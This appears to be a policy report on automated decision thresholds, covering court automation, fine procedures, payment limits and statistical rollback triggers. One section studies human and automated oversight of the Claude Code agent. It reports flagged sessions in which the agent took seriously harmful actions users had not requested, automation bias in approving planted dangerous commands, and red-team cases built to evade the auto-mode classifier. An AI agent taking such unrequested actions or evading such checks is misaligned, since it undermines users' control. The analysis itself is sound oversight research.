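| State media | The one-click draft in Kunshan | Some judges rely on AI for reasoning as well as routine text | Reporters tend to feature successes |
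| Interviews with judges | Luo's fieldwork in Jiangsu | Alerts and templates can restrict judges | The interviews do not show how common this is |
| Independent analysis of case data | Wu and Lin's study in Shanghai | Assisted cases are faster, and judges accept more of the recommended sentences | The assisted cases may have been easier |

The official figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Newsgd, Shenzhen has 1,173 judges and more than 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 cases per judge, while the court's later announcement implies 495 per judge for 2024. From the higher starting point, the increase to 744 would be about 25%, half the headline figure. The two calculations may count different cases or judges.

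Similarly, Newsgd reports that civil and commercial judges closed 48.5% more cases each in the system's first full quarter, although the total number of these cases rose by 31%. This implies that about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, or that the court changed how it counted them. Part of the apparent gain per judge may be unrelated to AI.

It is unclear how widely the system is used. Newsgd says it had a part in 95% of Shenzhen's civil, commercial and administrative cases. Yet 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reported just over 600,000 cases in the system's first two years, less than half of the about 1.4 million the courts would have handled. The larger figure may include other kinds of case, such as the enforcement of earlier judgments, which might explain the gap. "Use" could also mean anything from checking a form to drafting the whole judgment.

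The Shenzhen court's most encouraging figure on quality is a 24% fall in the appeal rate, reported in 2025, but fewer appeals do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 judgments used to be appealed and 10 were overturned. If 76 were now appealed and 10 were still overturned, the court would be making at least as many errors as before, and the share of appeals that succeeded would have risen from 10% to 13%. People may also appeal less because they expect a higher court using the same software to give the same answer.

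The published figures don't include reversal rates for AI-drafted judgments. CGTN says internet courts are reversed less often than traditional courts, but it gives no numbers, and internet courts handle different disputes. A useful study would compare similar cases with and without an AI draft, and report the share of judgments overturned, both among those appealed and among all judgments. Even this could miss errors if the appeal judges used the same system, so the courts would also need blind audits of a random sample of judgments.

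The trial in 23 courts would be a good opportunity to collect this evidence. The Supreme People's Court could compare these courts with similar ones that do not yet have the system, and publish how often judges change a draft's outcome, how many alerts they receive and how often they keep their original decision.

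## Do thresholds stay put or creep upward?

Published money limits usually stay the same for years and then jump, often by more than inflation. An institution can also expand automation without changing the limit, by adding new types of case, giving the machine more of the work, or letting human review weaken. Either change is upward creep if it lets machines decide more alone without fresh evidence that the added cases are safe to automate.

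### Four ways a line can move

| Movement | Example | Where an outsider could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The money limit rises | German local courts went from €5,000 to €10,000 in 2026 | In the rule |
| New types of case join | The AI Arbitrator went from construction to commercial disputes | In a separate list, an announcement or release notes |
| The machine does more of the work | Shenzhen's courts went from digital files to AI-drafted judgments | In the software |
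| Human review becomes nominal | An employee at Revenue NSW approved thousands of cases a day from green lights | In data on how often reviewers change an outcome |

Only the first movement changes the stated limit. China's ban on AI decisions, for example, has not changed since December 2022, but software now does more of the drafting and each judge in Shenzhen handles many more cases.

Traffic cameras show how an automated system can take on new types of case. Western Australia's cameras detect speeding, phone use and seatbelt offences. Once an agency has the cameras, trailers and staff, adding another offence mostly requires new software and some training. A cap on the size of each fine would stay the same as offences were added, although many more drivers would be fined.

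### Money limits after inflation

Inflation lowers a fixed limit a little every year in real terms, because the amount at stake in the same dispute rises and eventually exceeds the limit. A fair comparison is therefore between the new limit and the old one adjusted for inflation. The UK and Canadian figures in the last column are rough calculations from consumer price indices. The German figure uses the 70% rise in prices since 1993 given in *Wir stärken die Amtsgerichte*, a statement by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion).

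| Limit | Before | After | Old limit after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims, England and Wales | £1,000 (July 1991) | £3,000 (January 1996) | £1,100 |
| Small claims, England and Wales | £3,000 | £5,000 (by 2000) | £3,200 |
| Small claims, England and Wales | £5,000 | £10,000 (April 2013) | £6,700 |
| Small claims, England and Wales | £10,000 | £10,000 (2026) | £14,500 |
| Local courts, Germany | €5,000 (1993, then DM 10,000) | €10,000 (January 2026) | €8,500 |
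| Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia | C$5,000 (2017) | C$5,000 (2025) | C$6,300 |
| Contactless card payment, UK | £10 (2007) | £100 (October 2021) | £14 |
| Contactless card payment, UK | £100 | No fixed cap (March 2026) | £125 |
| Small claims, China | 30% of the province's average yearly wage (2013) | 50% (January 2022) | Rises with wages |

The court limits are only indirect evidence about automation, because they determine a case's procedure, not who decides it. But lawmakers who set them must similarly decide how much care a case of a given size deserves. A later rule automating "small claims" would also probably adopt the limit then in force.

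England's small claims limit has the longest record. Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, lists five limits, from £75 in October 1973 to £1,000 in July 1991. The £75 would be worth roughly £1,000 today, so the current limit is about ten times as high in real terms. All three increases since 1991 exceeded inflation, but the limit has not changed since 2013 (Solicitor News, *Small Claims Limit UK*, 2026), and inflation has since reduced its value by about 30%.

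In 1993 John Taylor, a minister in the department responsible for the courts, told Parliament that raising the small-claims limit might bring in cases "of greater complexity than those for which the procedure was designed" (Hansard (1993)), and he wanted suitable procedures in place first. When the limit tripled in 1996, parties could apply to leave the small-claims procedure. They made 712 applications that year, and courts granted 586, or 82% (Hansard (1997)). Courts evidently agreed that many of these cases did not belong there, but the figures exclude any parties who had the same problem and did not apply.

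The 1996 increase left out personal injury claims. The Law Gazette reported that the government was collecting statistics on applications to leave the small claims procedure and planned to study litigants' experience of it. In *Access to Justice*, the final report of a review of the civil courts, Lord Woolf made no further specific proposals for small claims. He suggested only that the position might be reviewed again once the results of this research were available.

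The case for the 2013 increase in the small claims limit depended more on cost. According to MoneySavingExpert (2011), the government argued that inflation had pushed some claims over the old limit, where they cost too much to handle. It suggested a new limit of £10,000, £15,000 or £25,000, and preferred £15,000. The limit rose to £10,000 (Stinson, 2013, *Small claims court limit up to £10,000*). Inflation accounts for about a third of that increase.

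Germany's increase was much closer to inflation, and it was meant to address too few cases rather than too many. Pinsent Masons' *Update of German civil procedure rules could bring AI to the fore* explains that civil caseloads at local courts, where parties do not need a lawyer, had been falling for decades. This threatened the smaller courts, so parliament sent them more work. The same reform raised the limit below which a local court can largely choose its own procedure from €600 to €1,000, and raised the minimum value for an appeal by the same amount. A losing party with €800 at stake can therefore no longer appeal as before, and any mistakes in such cases are now less likely to come to light.

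China's limit, by contrast, rises automatically with wages. Indexing keeps a threshold from eroding and removes inflation as an argument for raising it. The 2021 reform therefore needed some other justification for raising the limit from 30% to 50% of the average yearly wage and letting parties agree to use the procedure for claims up to twice that wage.

### A payment limit that banks chose to keep

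A contactless limit caps how much someone can spend by tapping a card without entering a PIN. The PIN is a check that the right person is paying, so the limit works like a stakes threshold for skipping that check. UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes that customers also have to enter their PIN after a certain number of payments, or after at most £300 of spending. This background limit works like the cap on total debt suggested earlier, because it catches small sums that add up.

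In March 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) removed the £100 cap on contactless payments for providers with strong fraud controls. Linklaters' *FCA lays groundwork for scrapping contactless limit* describes the replacement as an exemption for payments with a low risk of fraud, judged partly by how the customer normally pays. The threshold is now each provider's own assessment of risk instead of a fixed sum that anyone could check.

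This could have led to a rapid rise in limits, but White (2026), in *Banks and payment firms can now scrap the £100 contactless limit*, found that most of the providers White's outlet contacted would not offer higher limits at launch. The FCA had predicted this in *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*.

A likely reason is that banks still have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high pays for much of the resulting fraud. An agency that automates fines does not face the same cost, because the people it wrongly fines bear most of it. The exemption also depends on fraud levels. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a provider is skipping the PIN for payments that do not qualify.

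### France's fixed fines: from minor offences to crimes

France has extended fixed fines, a quick procedure for minor offences, to some more serious ones. The fines already covered *contraventions*, the lowest class of offence, which includes most traffic violations. In 2016 parliament allowed them for some *délits*, a more serious class of offence that can lead to prison and normally goes on a criminal record.

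A police officer who sees such an offence writes an electronic report on the spot, without an investigation. The person does not go to a police station and has 45 days to pay a fixed sum. No judge considers the case unless the person contests the fine. The procedure is not fully automated, because an officer decides that the offence took place, but it shows how far a shortcut for small cases can spread.

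In April 2026 Damien Cazé of the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, told a parliamentary committee that its auditors had found a ninefold increase in these fines between 2019 and 2024, to 497,600, or about a tenth of all recorded *délits*. Parliament repeatedly added offences to the list, which now contains 91. Only 30 of these are usable in practice, including 16 that are still in trials (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 081*, 2026).

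The auditors objected more to the type of offence than to the number. The procedure was meant for common offences that are simple to establish, such as driving without insurance. The newer ones include unlawfully occupying the entrance hall of an apartment building, for which an officer may have to read the building's rules and local fire-safety orders, which are seldom at hand. For sexist insults, the officer has to judge whether a remark was degrading. Such offences do not suit a decision made in a few minutes on the street, whatever the size of the fine.

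Irregular fines grew faster than fines overall. In a parliamentary question, Eva Sas, a member of the National Assembly, quotes the audit office's finding that the share of irregular fines rose from 0.6% in 2021 to 8.6% in 2024 (Sas, in *Pratiques de surverbalisation et d'amendes abusives des forces de l'ordre*). Over the same period, the total number of fines grew to two and a half times its 2021 level. Together, these figures imply about 1,200 irregular fines in 2021 and nearly 43,000 in 2024. Closer checking could explain part of the rise, but the number of contested fines also quadrupled.

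Prosecutors in Rennes check reports for errors before the fines go out. Between 2019 and 2024 they sent 50,000 doubtful cases to local prosecutors, who dropped 79% of them. About a third of the dropped cases involved no offence, or one the officer had not properly established. This is real human review, but the committee's chair, Éric Coquerel, noted that the growth in fines had strained the Rennes office.

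The fixed fine can also be higher than a court's fine. Driving without insurance carries a €750 fine under the procedure, nearly twice the €383 that courts impose on average.

Parliament had arranged for evidence but did not wait for it:

- A 2019 law required the government to evaluate the procedure by January 2026.
- In January 2023, three years before that deadline, another law extended it to nearly a hundred more offences, by the count in Humbert, in *Taux de recouvrement des amendes forfaitaires délictuelles (AFD)*.
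- In March 2025 a justice ministry working group advised against any extension until experts had assessed the procedure, according to an opposition amendment on the website of the Assemblée nationale.
- In April 2026 the audit office said that reform should come before any new offences or any new kinds of officer who could issue the fines.
- On 21 July 2026 the National Assembly gave final approval to a security law (Assemblée nationale's *Texte adopté n° 340* (2026)). It adds a €300 fixed fine for certain fireworks offences (Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026 annexe* (2026)) and raises the existing one for drug use (Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026)).

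Opposition members also complained about a trial of fixed fines for street racing, which had started under the 2023 law. They said the government was extending it without having given parliament the report the law required (Assemblée nationale).

Still, the procedure has not expanded as far as the government once wanted. According to a text from the Senate, the upper house, the plan was to cover almost 3,400 offences, every *délit* punishable by a fine alone or by less than a year in prison. Parliament cut this back on the advice of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws. A separate bill would let municipal police issue the fines too. The Senate has passed it, but France urbaine's *Projet de loi polices municipales* (2026) shows that associations of local officials were protesting in September 2026 about another delay before the National Assembly considered it.

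### When users move the line themselves

People who use AI agents often decide how much the software may do alone. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each of these actions by default, but users could turn the requests off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users automatically approved an AI agent's actions more often as they gained experience. New users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. The share passed 40% among people with about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods between the agent starting and stopping work) compared with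 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports that view. But users did not interrupt the other 91% of turns, and the data cannot show how closely they were watching. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early.

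There is some evidence that Anthropic's own employees trusted the agent more as it performed better. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A stakes threshold is supposed to increase human involvement in complex work, at least where that work is also more consequential. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

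The stakes can also grow while the permissions stay the same. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average value rose 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. A user who allowed a type of command in October was probably applying that permission to more valuable work by April.

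*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year. In one of them, Claude Cowork, a user who had let the agent read or delete files in a folder could not later withdraw that access, so the threshold could move up but not down.

Other developers have kept their threshold where it was. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computations. The platform has three levels of autonomy: the agent only makes suggestions, it acts but asks before riskier steps, or it acts without asking. The developers chose the middle level and had not moved any class of action to the highest. Agents can edit files in the user's project freely but must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because writing there could change the agent's own permissions.

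### Why lines move

The simplest cause of upward creep is that adding cases to an existing system is cheap. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh uses street cameras to show how one step can make the next more likely. Some voters might accept cameras that only record, but reject the full cost of cameras that also identify people. Once the city has paid for the recording cameras, adding identification costs little, and those voters may no longer object on cost. The same reasoning applies to adding phone detection to a speed camera.

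Volokh also describes how people tend to ignore small changes, so a series of them can add up to something they would have opposed as a single proposal. People may also take an existing law as evidence that its principle is sound. France's older fixed fines for traffic violations could have had this effect when parliament considered fines for *délits*, although critics argued that the consequences for people were more serious (Assemblée nationale). None of these mechanisms makes a further step inevitable, but Volokh argues that someone who fears a further step should be able to say which mechanism would cause it.

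Bert-Jaap Koops, a law and technology scholar, defines function creep more narrowly in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021). A new use for an old system counts only if it transforms what the system is for and happens so imperceptibly that people have no proper chance to contest it. France's list of offences grew through public votes, so it fits this definition less well than a human check that gradually becomes nominal.

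Revenue is a less consistent explanation. Camera fines do bring in money, and not all of it goes to road safety. An amendment on the Assemblée nationale's website cites the audit office's finding that 38% of spending from France's camera-fine account in 2024 went towards reducing state debt. But the fixed fines for *délits* bring in little for their size. On average, only 24% of people pay before the surcharge, and €1.1 billion in surcharged fines remains unpaid. Convenience for the police probably explains more of the growth of these fines. Cazé said officers use them to show their presence, particularly in dense urban areas.

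Convenience can also weaken the checks that would reveal errors. The audit office recommended that police forces review the fines internally. The national police leadership opposed this because it would slow the procedure, but the gendarmerie and the Paris police authority did not oppose it.

Losing trained reviewers can make an earlier decision to automate look better than it was. If an agency had cut its staff as deeply as Portugal did for payment orders, returning to human decisions would be slow and expensive, and new reviewers would make more mistakes at first. Higher review costs and more reviewer errors both raise the threshold under the formula given earlier, even if the machine has not improved.

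Finally, people who review a machine's work tend to stop looking closely and accept its suggestions too readily, which is known as automation bias. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

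The testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so repetition seems to have mattered as well as trust in the machine. Anthropic also tried the same commands on "auto mode", in which a second piece of software approves or blocks each action. That software blocked 89% of them.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
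|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had also checked every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped six more, raising the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%. But a person who saw fewer requests might have checked each one more carefully, and testers on a practice project had less to lose than people working on their own code.

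In everyday use, people similarly approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They seem to examine proposals more carefully when each one covers a substantial decision. An institution might therefore get more careful review by giving its reviewers fewer, larger decisions.

### Justified learning or creep?

Thresholds can also rise for a good reason. An institution that automates small cases first may find that the machine makes few mistakes and decide that larger cases are safe to automate too. The chance to learn this was one of the arguments for starting small, and an institution that never raised its threshold after good results would be wasting people's time.

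A justified increase based on what an institution has learned can look the same from outside as creep, because the machine decides more in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the institution published new evidence about errors before it changed the threshold. The table applies this test to several changes. For the court limits, the question is whether the simpler procedure was accurate enough for larger claims.

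| Change | Evidence beforehand | What the timing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| English small claims, 2013 | The government's stated reasons were inflation and cost | The case for change was not based on accuracy |
| German local courts, 2026 | The stated reasons were inflation and falling caseloads | Mostly a correction for inflation |
| French fixed fines, January 2023 | The required evaluation was not due until 2026 | Expansion without waiting for evidence |
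| French fixed fines, July 2026 | The audit office had reported rising errors and advised reform first | Expansion against the evidence |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, August 2026 | Anthropic published several tests a week earlier | Learning, according to an interested party |
| Auto mode in other Claude apps, October 2026 | The published tests covered only Claude Code | Evidence from one use applied to others |

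Auto mode comes closest to passing. Anthropic previewed it in March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users in July (Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026)). Anthropic published its test results on 7 August and made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August. Besides the experiment, it had examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

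These results are limited because Anthropic sells the product, flagged sessions are not a random sample, and users may choose auto mode for different kinds of work. Still, anyone who disagreed with the change could examine the figures before it took effect. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, test auto mode with invented cases designed to get past it. The share of such cases that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

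Auto mode increased the machine's authority in practice only for users who still read its permission requests. For those who had stopped checking, software that blocks dangerous commands is more protection than they had before. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of users had written rules that let some or all commands run without asking. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the default does not enforce this.

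The same evidence gives weaker support for the October extension. An agent that handles someone's email can make different mistakes from one that writes code, and an email is harder to take back than an edit to a file. Anthropic says it used what it had learned to improve auto mode in all its products, which is a reason to expect good results but not a measurement of them.

The test works only if the evidence comes from the cases that would be added. Suppose an agency automates penalties below €500 and wants to raise the limit to €1,000. Its error rate on the smaller penalties is a poor guide to the larger ones if those involve more complicated facts. The agency could have the software propose decisions on penalties between €500 and €1,000 while people continue to decide those cases independently, then audit a random sample of the proposals. If the auditors examined 150 and found no errors,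 the agency could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 2%.

An institution could also publish only favourable evidence. It could reduce this risk by announcing the sample size and the highest acceptable error rate before the audit begins. The French procedure required an evaluation, but no rule stopped parliament from adding offences before the evaluation arrived or after it turned out badly.

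The timing test works poorly when human review gradually becomes a formality, because nobody announces a date for the change. The line moves a little each time a tired reviewer approves a case without reading it. Institutions can notice this only by measuring reviewers regularly, for example with the planted errors described earlier. They should treat a fall in the share of errors caught as an unapproved increase in what the machine decides.

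## Which signals should trigger rollback?

Rollback means returning a class of cases from full automation to human decision, or lowering the threshold. A trigger is a measurement and a value, fixed in advance, at which rollback must begin. An agency that sets the value only after seeing a bad result will be tempted to continue automating, because by then it may owe refunds and have lost the staff who used to decide the cases.

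Most agencies know how many people object and how many of them succeed. These signals are cheap but easy to misread.

### Contest and overturn rates

According to Bunch's figures, Western Australia's transport department withdrew about 2,050 seatbelt fines in the first six months of its camera programme. That was about 61% of the seatbelt fines that drivers challenged, but just under 4% of all seatbelt fines.

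Neither percentage is the error rate, because nobody has checked the roughly 49,600 unchallenged fines, and some withdrawals were acts of leniency. The table shows how much the error rate varies with the number of unchallenged fines that were wrong and the number of withdrawals that were lenient.

| Unchallenged fines that were wrong | Withdrawn fines that were real mistakes | Error rate across all fines |
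|---|---|---|
| None | Half | 1.9% |
| None | All | 3.9% |
| 2% | Half | 3.8% |
| 10% | All | 13% |
| 61%, as among challenged fines | All | 61% |

The last row is very unlikely, but the published figures are compatible with any of the others. A random audit, in which people fully re-examine cases picked by chance, whether or not anyone complained, would narrow the range. Suppose auditors examined 300 of the unchallenged fines and found six wrong. The estimated error rate among unchallenged fines would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If half of the withdrawn fines were also real mistakes, the overall error rate would be between 2.6% and 6%.

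The overturn rate can even fall while the system gets worse. If a new app made objecting easy and 10,000 drivers objected, the department might withdraw 2,500 fines. The overturn rate would drop from 61% to 25%, even though more drivers had won. An agency learns more by recording why it cancelled each fine. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) puts dismissals at under 4% of recorded violations, but this total combines dismissals for equipment errors with those for emergency vehicles and administrative decisions. Ten cancellations in a month for the same equipment error would be a much clearer warning than a change in the total.

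The contest rate reacts sooner than the overturn rate because nobody has to decide the objections first. Suppose an agency issues 2,000 fines a week and drivers normally contest 6% of them, or 120. Chance alone would produce 152 or more objections in about one week in 500. If a fault affected 5% of fines and half of those drivers objected, the agency could expect about 164 objections and would probably notice. If the fault affected only 2%, it could expect about 138 and would probably miss it.

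A critical news story could also produce 164 objections even if the system had no fault. The sensible response to a jump in the contest rate is therefore a quick random audit of that week's fines rather than an immediate rollback.

### How many cases to audit

If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that n random audits include at least one affected case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of cases, 300 audits have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. The number of audits needed barely depends on how many cases the agency decides, so a small agency has to audit a larger share of its cases than a large one. If the fault affects only one case in 1,000, 300 audits have a 26% chance of including one, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

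The formula holds only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, the chance that 300 audits reveal a fault affecting 1% of decisions falls from 95% to 78%.

An agency that accepts some errors needs to know when there are more than usual. If the normal error rate is 1% and auditors examine 500 cases a month, they will find five errors on average. The table shows what happens if 11 errors in a month trigger rollback.

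| True error rate | Chance of reaching 11 errors in a month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 1.3% | 75 months |
| 1.5% | 14% | 7 months |
| 2% | 42% | 2.4 months |
| 3% | 89% | 1.1 months |

The trigger catches a tripling of errors almost at once and rarely gives a false alarm, but it is much slower to catch a 50% rise. Lowering it to nine errors would raise the chance of catching a 2% error rate in any given month to 67%, but would cause a false alarm in nearly 7% of normal months. The right choice depends on whether a needless return to human decisions does more harm than another month of errors.

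At half an hour per case, 500 audits would take 250 hours a month, or the work of one or two full-time employees.

### Cumulative-sum charts for slow drift

A monthly trigger ignores everything that happened in earlier months. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. Each month the agency takes the previous total, adds the new errors and subtracts a reference value. If the result is negative, it starts again from zero:

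new total = max(0, old total + errors this month − reference value)

For the same 500 audits, six is a suitable reference value because it is between the five errors expected normally and the 7.5 expected if the error rate rises to 1.5%. The agency acts when the total reaches eight.

| Month | Errors found | Errors minus six | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
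| 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

No month comes close to 11 errors, but the running total passes eight in the sixth month. On average, the running total takes just under six months to detect a rise to 1.5%, compared with just over seven for the monthly trigger. It also gives false alarms less often, about once in eight years instead of once in six. The monthly trigger is faster for a sudden jump to 3%, so an agency could use both and accept slightly more false alarms.

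### Germany's random tax audits

German law makes random audits a condition of using risk software in tax assessment. The software can clear a return, and the tax office can then issue the assessment without an official reading it. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax procedure law, sets four minimum requirements:

- The system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
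- Officials must examine the cases that the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick other cases for comprehensive review themselves.
- The authorities must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

The law gives no percentage. The tax administration in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate set a quota of 3%, then lowered it to 2%, the level in other states, starting with returns for 2018. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2% is about 26,000 cases, or over 2,000 a month. That is more than enough to detect small faults if officials examine the cases properly.

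Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's audit court, examined 488 of the randomly selected assessments and found faulty or inadequate work in 293, or 60%. Officials had treated the random cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones. They had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and they skipped simple checks, such as the distance between home and workplace, even when the claim looked doubtful.

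The 60% includes cases where officials failed to check something that may have been correct, so it is not an error rate for the software or for final tax bills. But working groups of federal and state officials use these reviews to decide how to adjust the risk rules nationwide. If an official approves a randomly selected case after a glance, it enters the statistics as evidence that the software correctly classified it as safe.

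The audit court recommended that officials examine random cases in full, request receipts, ignore any informal minimum sum and stop accepting claims merely because they sounded plausible. The tax administration replied that most of the cases predated new training and that officials were now correcting more returns.

Through these mistakes, officials undercharged taxpayers by more than €184,000 and overcharged them by almost €9,000. Appeals would probably have revealed only the overcharges, which made up less than 5% of the money involved.

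Audits of cases chosen for their risk measure errors in those cases, not across the whole caseload. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Steuerprüfungen bei den Veranlagungsstellen der Finanzämter* (2018) covers complex, high-income returns that another state's auditors selected deliberately. They found errors in the parts left to the software in 11.1% of income tax assessments, and in the parts handled by officials in 43.4%. These rates are not a fair comparison of reliability because, as the auditors point out, the software passes most of the difficult questions in such returns to officials and keeps the simple ones.

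More worryingly, the error rate for the software's part rose from 12.7% for 2012 to 14.4% for 2013 and 16.2% for 2014. Differences in which returns the auditors picked may explain some of this, but a cumulative-sum chart is meant to catch this kind of gradual rise. The rate for 2015 was 11.5%, though the auditors considered it too early to judge that year.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because the authorities keep the technical details secret to stop people gaming the system, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes. State audit courts are an exception. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), from Bavaria's audit court (ORH), reports that the system still had flaws more than ten years after its introduction and recommends giving higher priority to the IT projects for checking it.

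### Baltimore's speed cameras

In 2012 Baltimore had 83 speed cameras, which the contractor Xerox State and Local Solutions owned and operated. That year the *Baltimore Sun* found that at least seven of them were prone to fining drivers who were not speeding. The city put the error rate at a quarter of one per cent, according to CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014), but other estimates were much higher.

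| Source | What it measured | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| City officials | Cameras run by Xerox | 0.25% |
| Xerox, December 2012 | Five cameras it then switched off | 5.2% |
| URS, a consultancy hired by the city | 933 tickets from 37 camera locations | 10.6% |
| URS, counting "questionable" tickets as errors | The same 933 tickets | 36.2% |

*Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors* reports that the five cameras Xerox switched off had issued at least 15,000 tickets. URS independently checked the recorded speeds against the distance each car moved between the ticket's two photographs, which were taken a fraction of a second apart. In half a second, a car travels about one car length at 20 mph and two at 40 mph. TheNewspaper.com's *Maryland* explains this method and reports that 25 of the 37 locations had produced faulty tickets, with 58% wrong at the worst location.

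URS took the first 26 tickets from each location after 15 May 2012 rather than a random sample, so a quiet camera counted as much as a busy one. Tickets issued by the same camera within a short period also tend to share faults. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the 933 tickets would be about as informative as 160 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about five percentage points instead of two. Even so, the city's error rate of 0.25% is hard to believe, because it would have produced two or three faulty tickets and URS found about 99.

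The average also doesn't show which cameras were at fault. A camera with a true error rate of 0.25% would make two or more errors in only about one in 500 checks of 26 tickets. A rule to switch off any camera with two or more errors would therefore have caught the worst cameras, with little risk of switching off accurate ones.

URS finished its report in April 2013, eleven months after drivers had received the tickets it examined, and Xerox's contract had already ended. At 700,000 tickets a year, the city would have issued about 640,000 more in that time. The city did not publish the result, which *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) revealed in January 2014. *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams* (Techdirt, 2014) calculated that a 10% error rate would mean 70,000 wrong tickets a year, worth $2.8 million.

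*Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (Baltimore Mayor's Office, 2014) calls the audit inconclusive and says officials had already taken the cameras offline because of errors, cancelled faulty tickets and paid refunds. It adds that the programme would stay offline until the city could vouch for its accuracy. Baltimore therefore carried out a full rollback, but the statement doesn't suggest that the city had set a trigger beforehand.

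The cameras later returned. *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets* reports that figures from the city comptroller implied an error rate of at least 2.9% over ten months. Whether that justified a second shutdown depends on what error rate the city considered acceptable, and that limit is easier to set before anyone knows the result.

### Errors that nobody contests

Wrongful clearances can go unchecked in New York City's speed camera program. The contractor, Verra, discards recordings it considers unusable, and city staff review only those it accepts. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024) examined a random sample of 195 of the roughly 425,000 recordings that Verra discarded in six weeks. Verra had wrongly discarded 12 of them and could not produce evidence to justify discarding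 another 11.

Counting the discarded recordings from each camera would have pointed to the problem sooner. In December 2022 Verra discarded 950 of 1,031 recordings from one camera in Brooklyn. A camera in Queens produced only 13 tickets from 702 recordings. Most of the discarded recordings from these two cameras were labeled "no vehicle present", a category Verra admitted it had applied incorrectly. The city could not check because its contract gave it no access to the images, which Verra deleted after 45 days.

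Maryland's evaluators had a similar problem. Contractors held most of the camera data, and one local authority could supply none because of a contract dispute. An agency therefore needs a contractual right to the data before it issues the first fine, or it may not be able to measure the signal that should trigger rollback.

Queensland checks its phone and seatbelt cameras weekly and holds quarterly performance reviews. The revenue office attends these reviews, and the transport department passes its feedback to the contractor. The contract sets targets for the software's accuracy. Weekly checks can catch a fault long before an annual audit would, but the Queensland Audit Office mentions no error rate at which fines must stop.

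### People who never respond

A rise in the share of people who neither pay nor object can mean that letters are going to old addresses, and it makes the contest rate less informative. But it can also result from weak enforcement. In Maryland, owners had paid 64% of speed camera tickets for vehicles registered in the state, compared with 26% for vehicles from Virginia. Maryland can refuse to renew a resident's vehicle registration over unpaid tickets, but it has no such power over a Virginian. The difference probably reflects enforcement more than the accuracy of the cameras.

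This signal is also slow, because an agency has to wait for the deadline to pass. The agency could find out more by contacting 100 randomly chosen people who have not responded, by phone or in person, and asking whether they knew about the decision. If many did not, it should stop treating silence as acceptance, even if every decision in the sample was correct.

### Reviewers who agree too often or too fast

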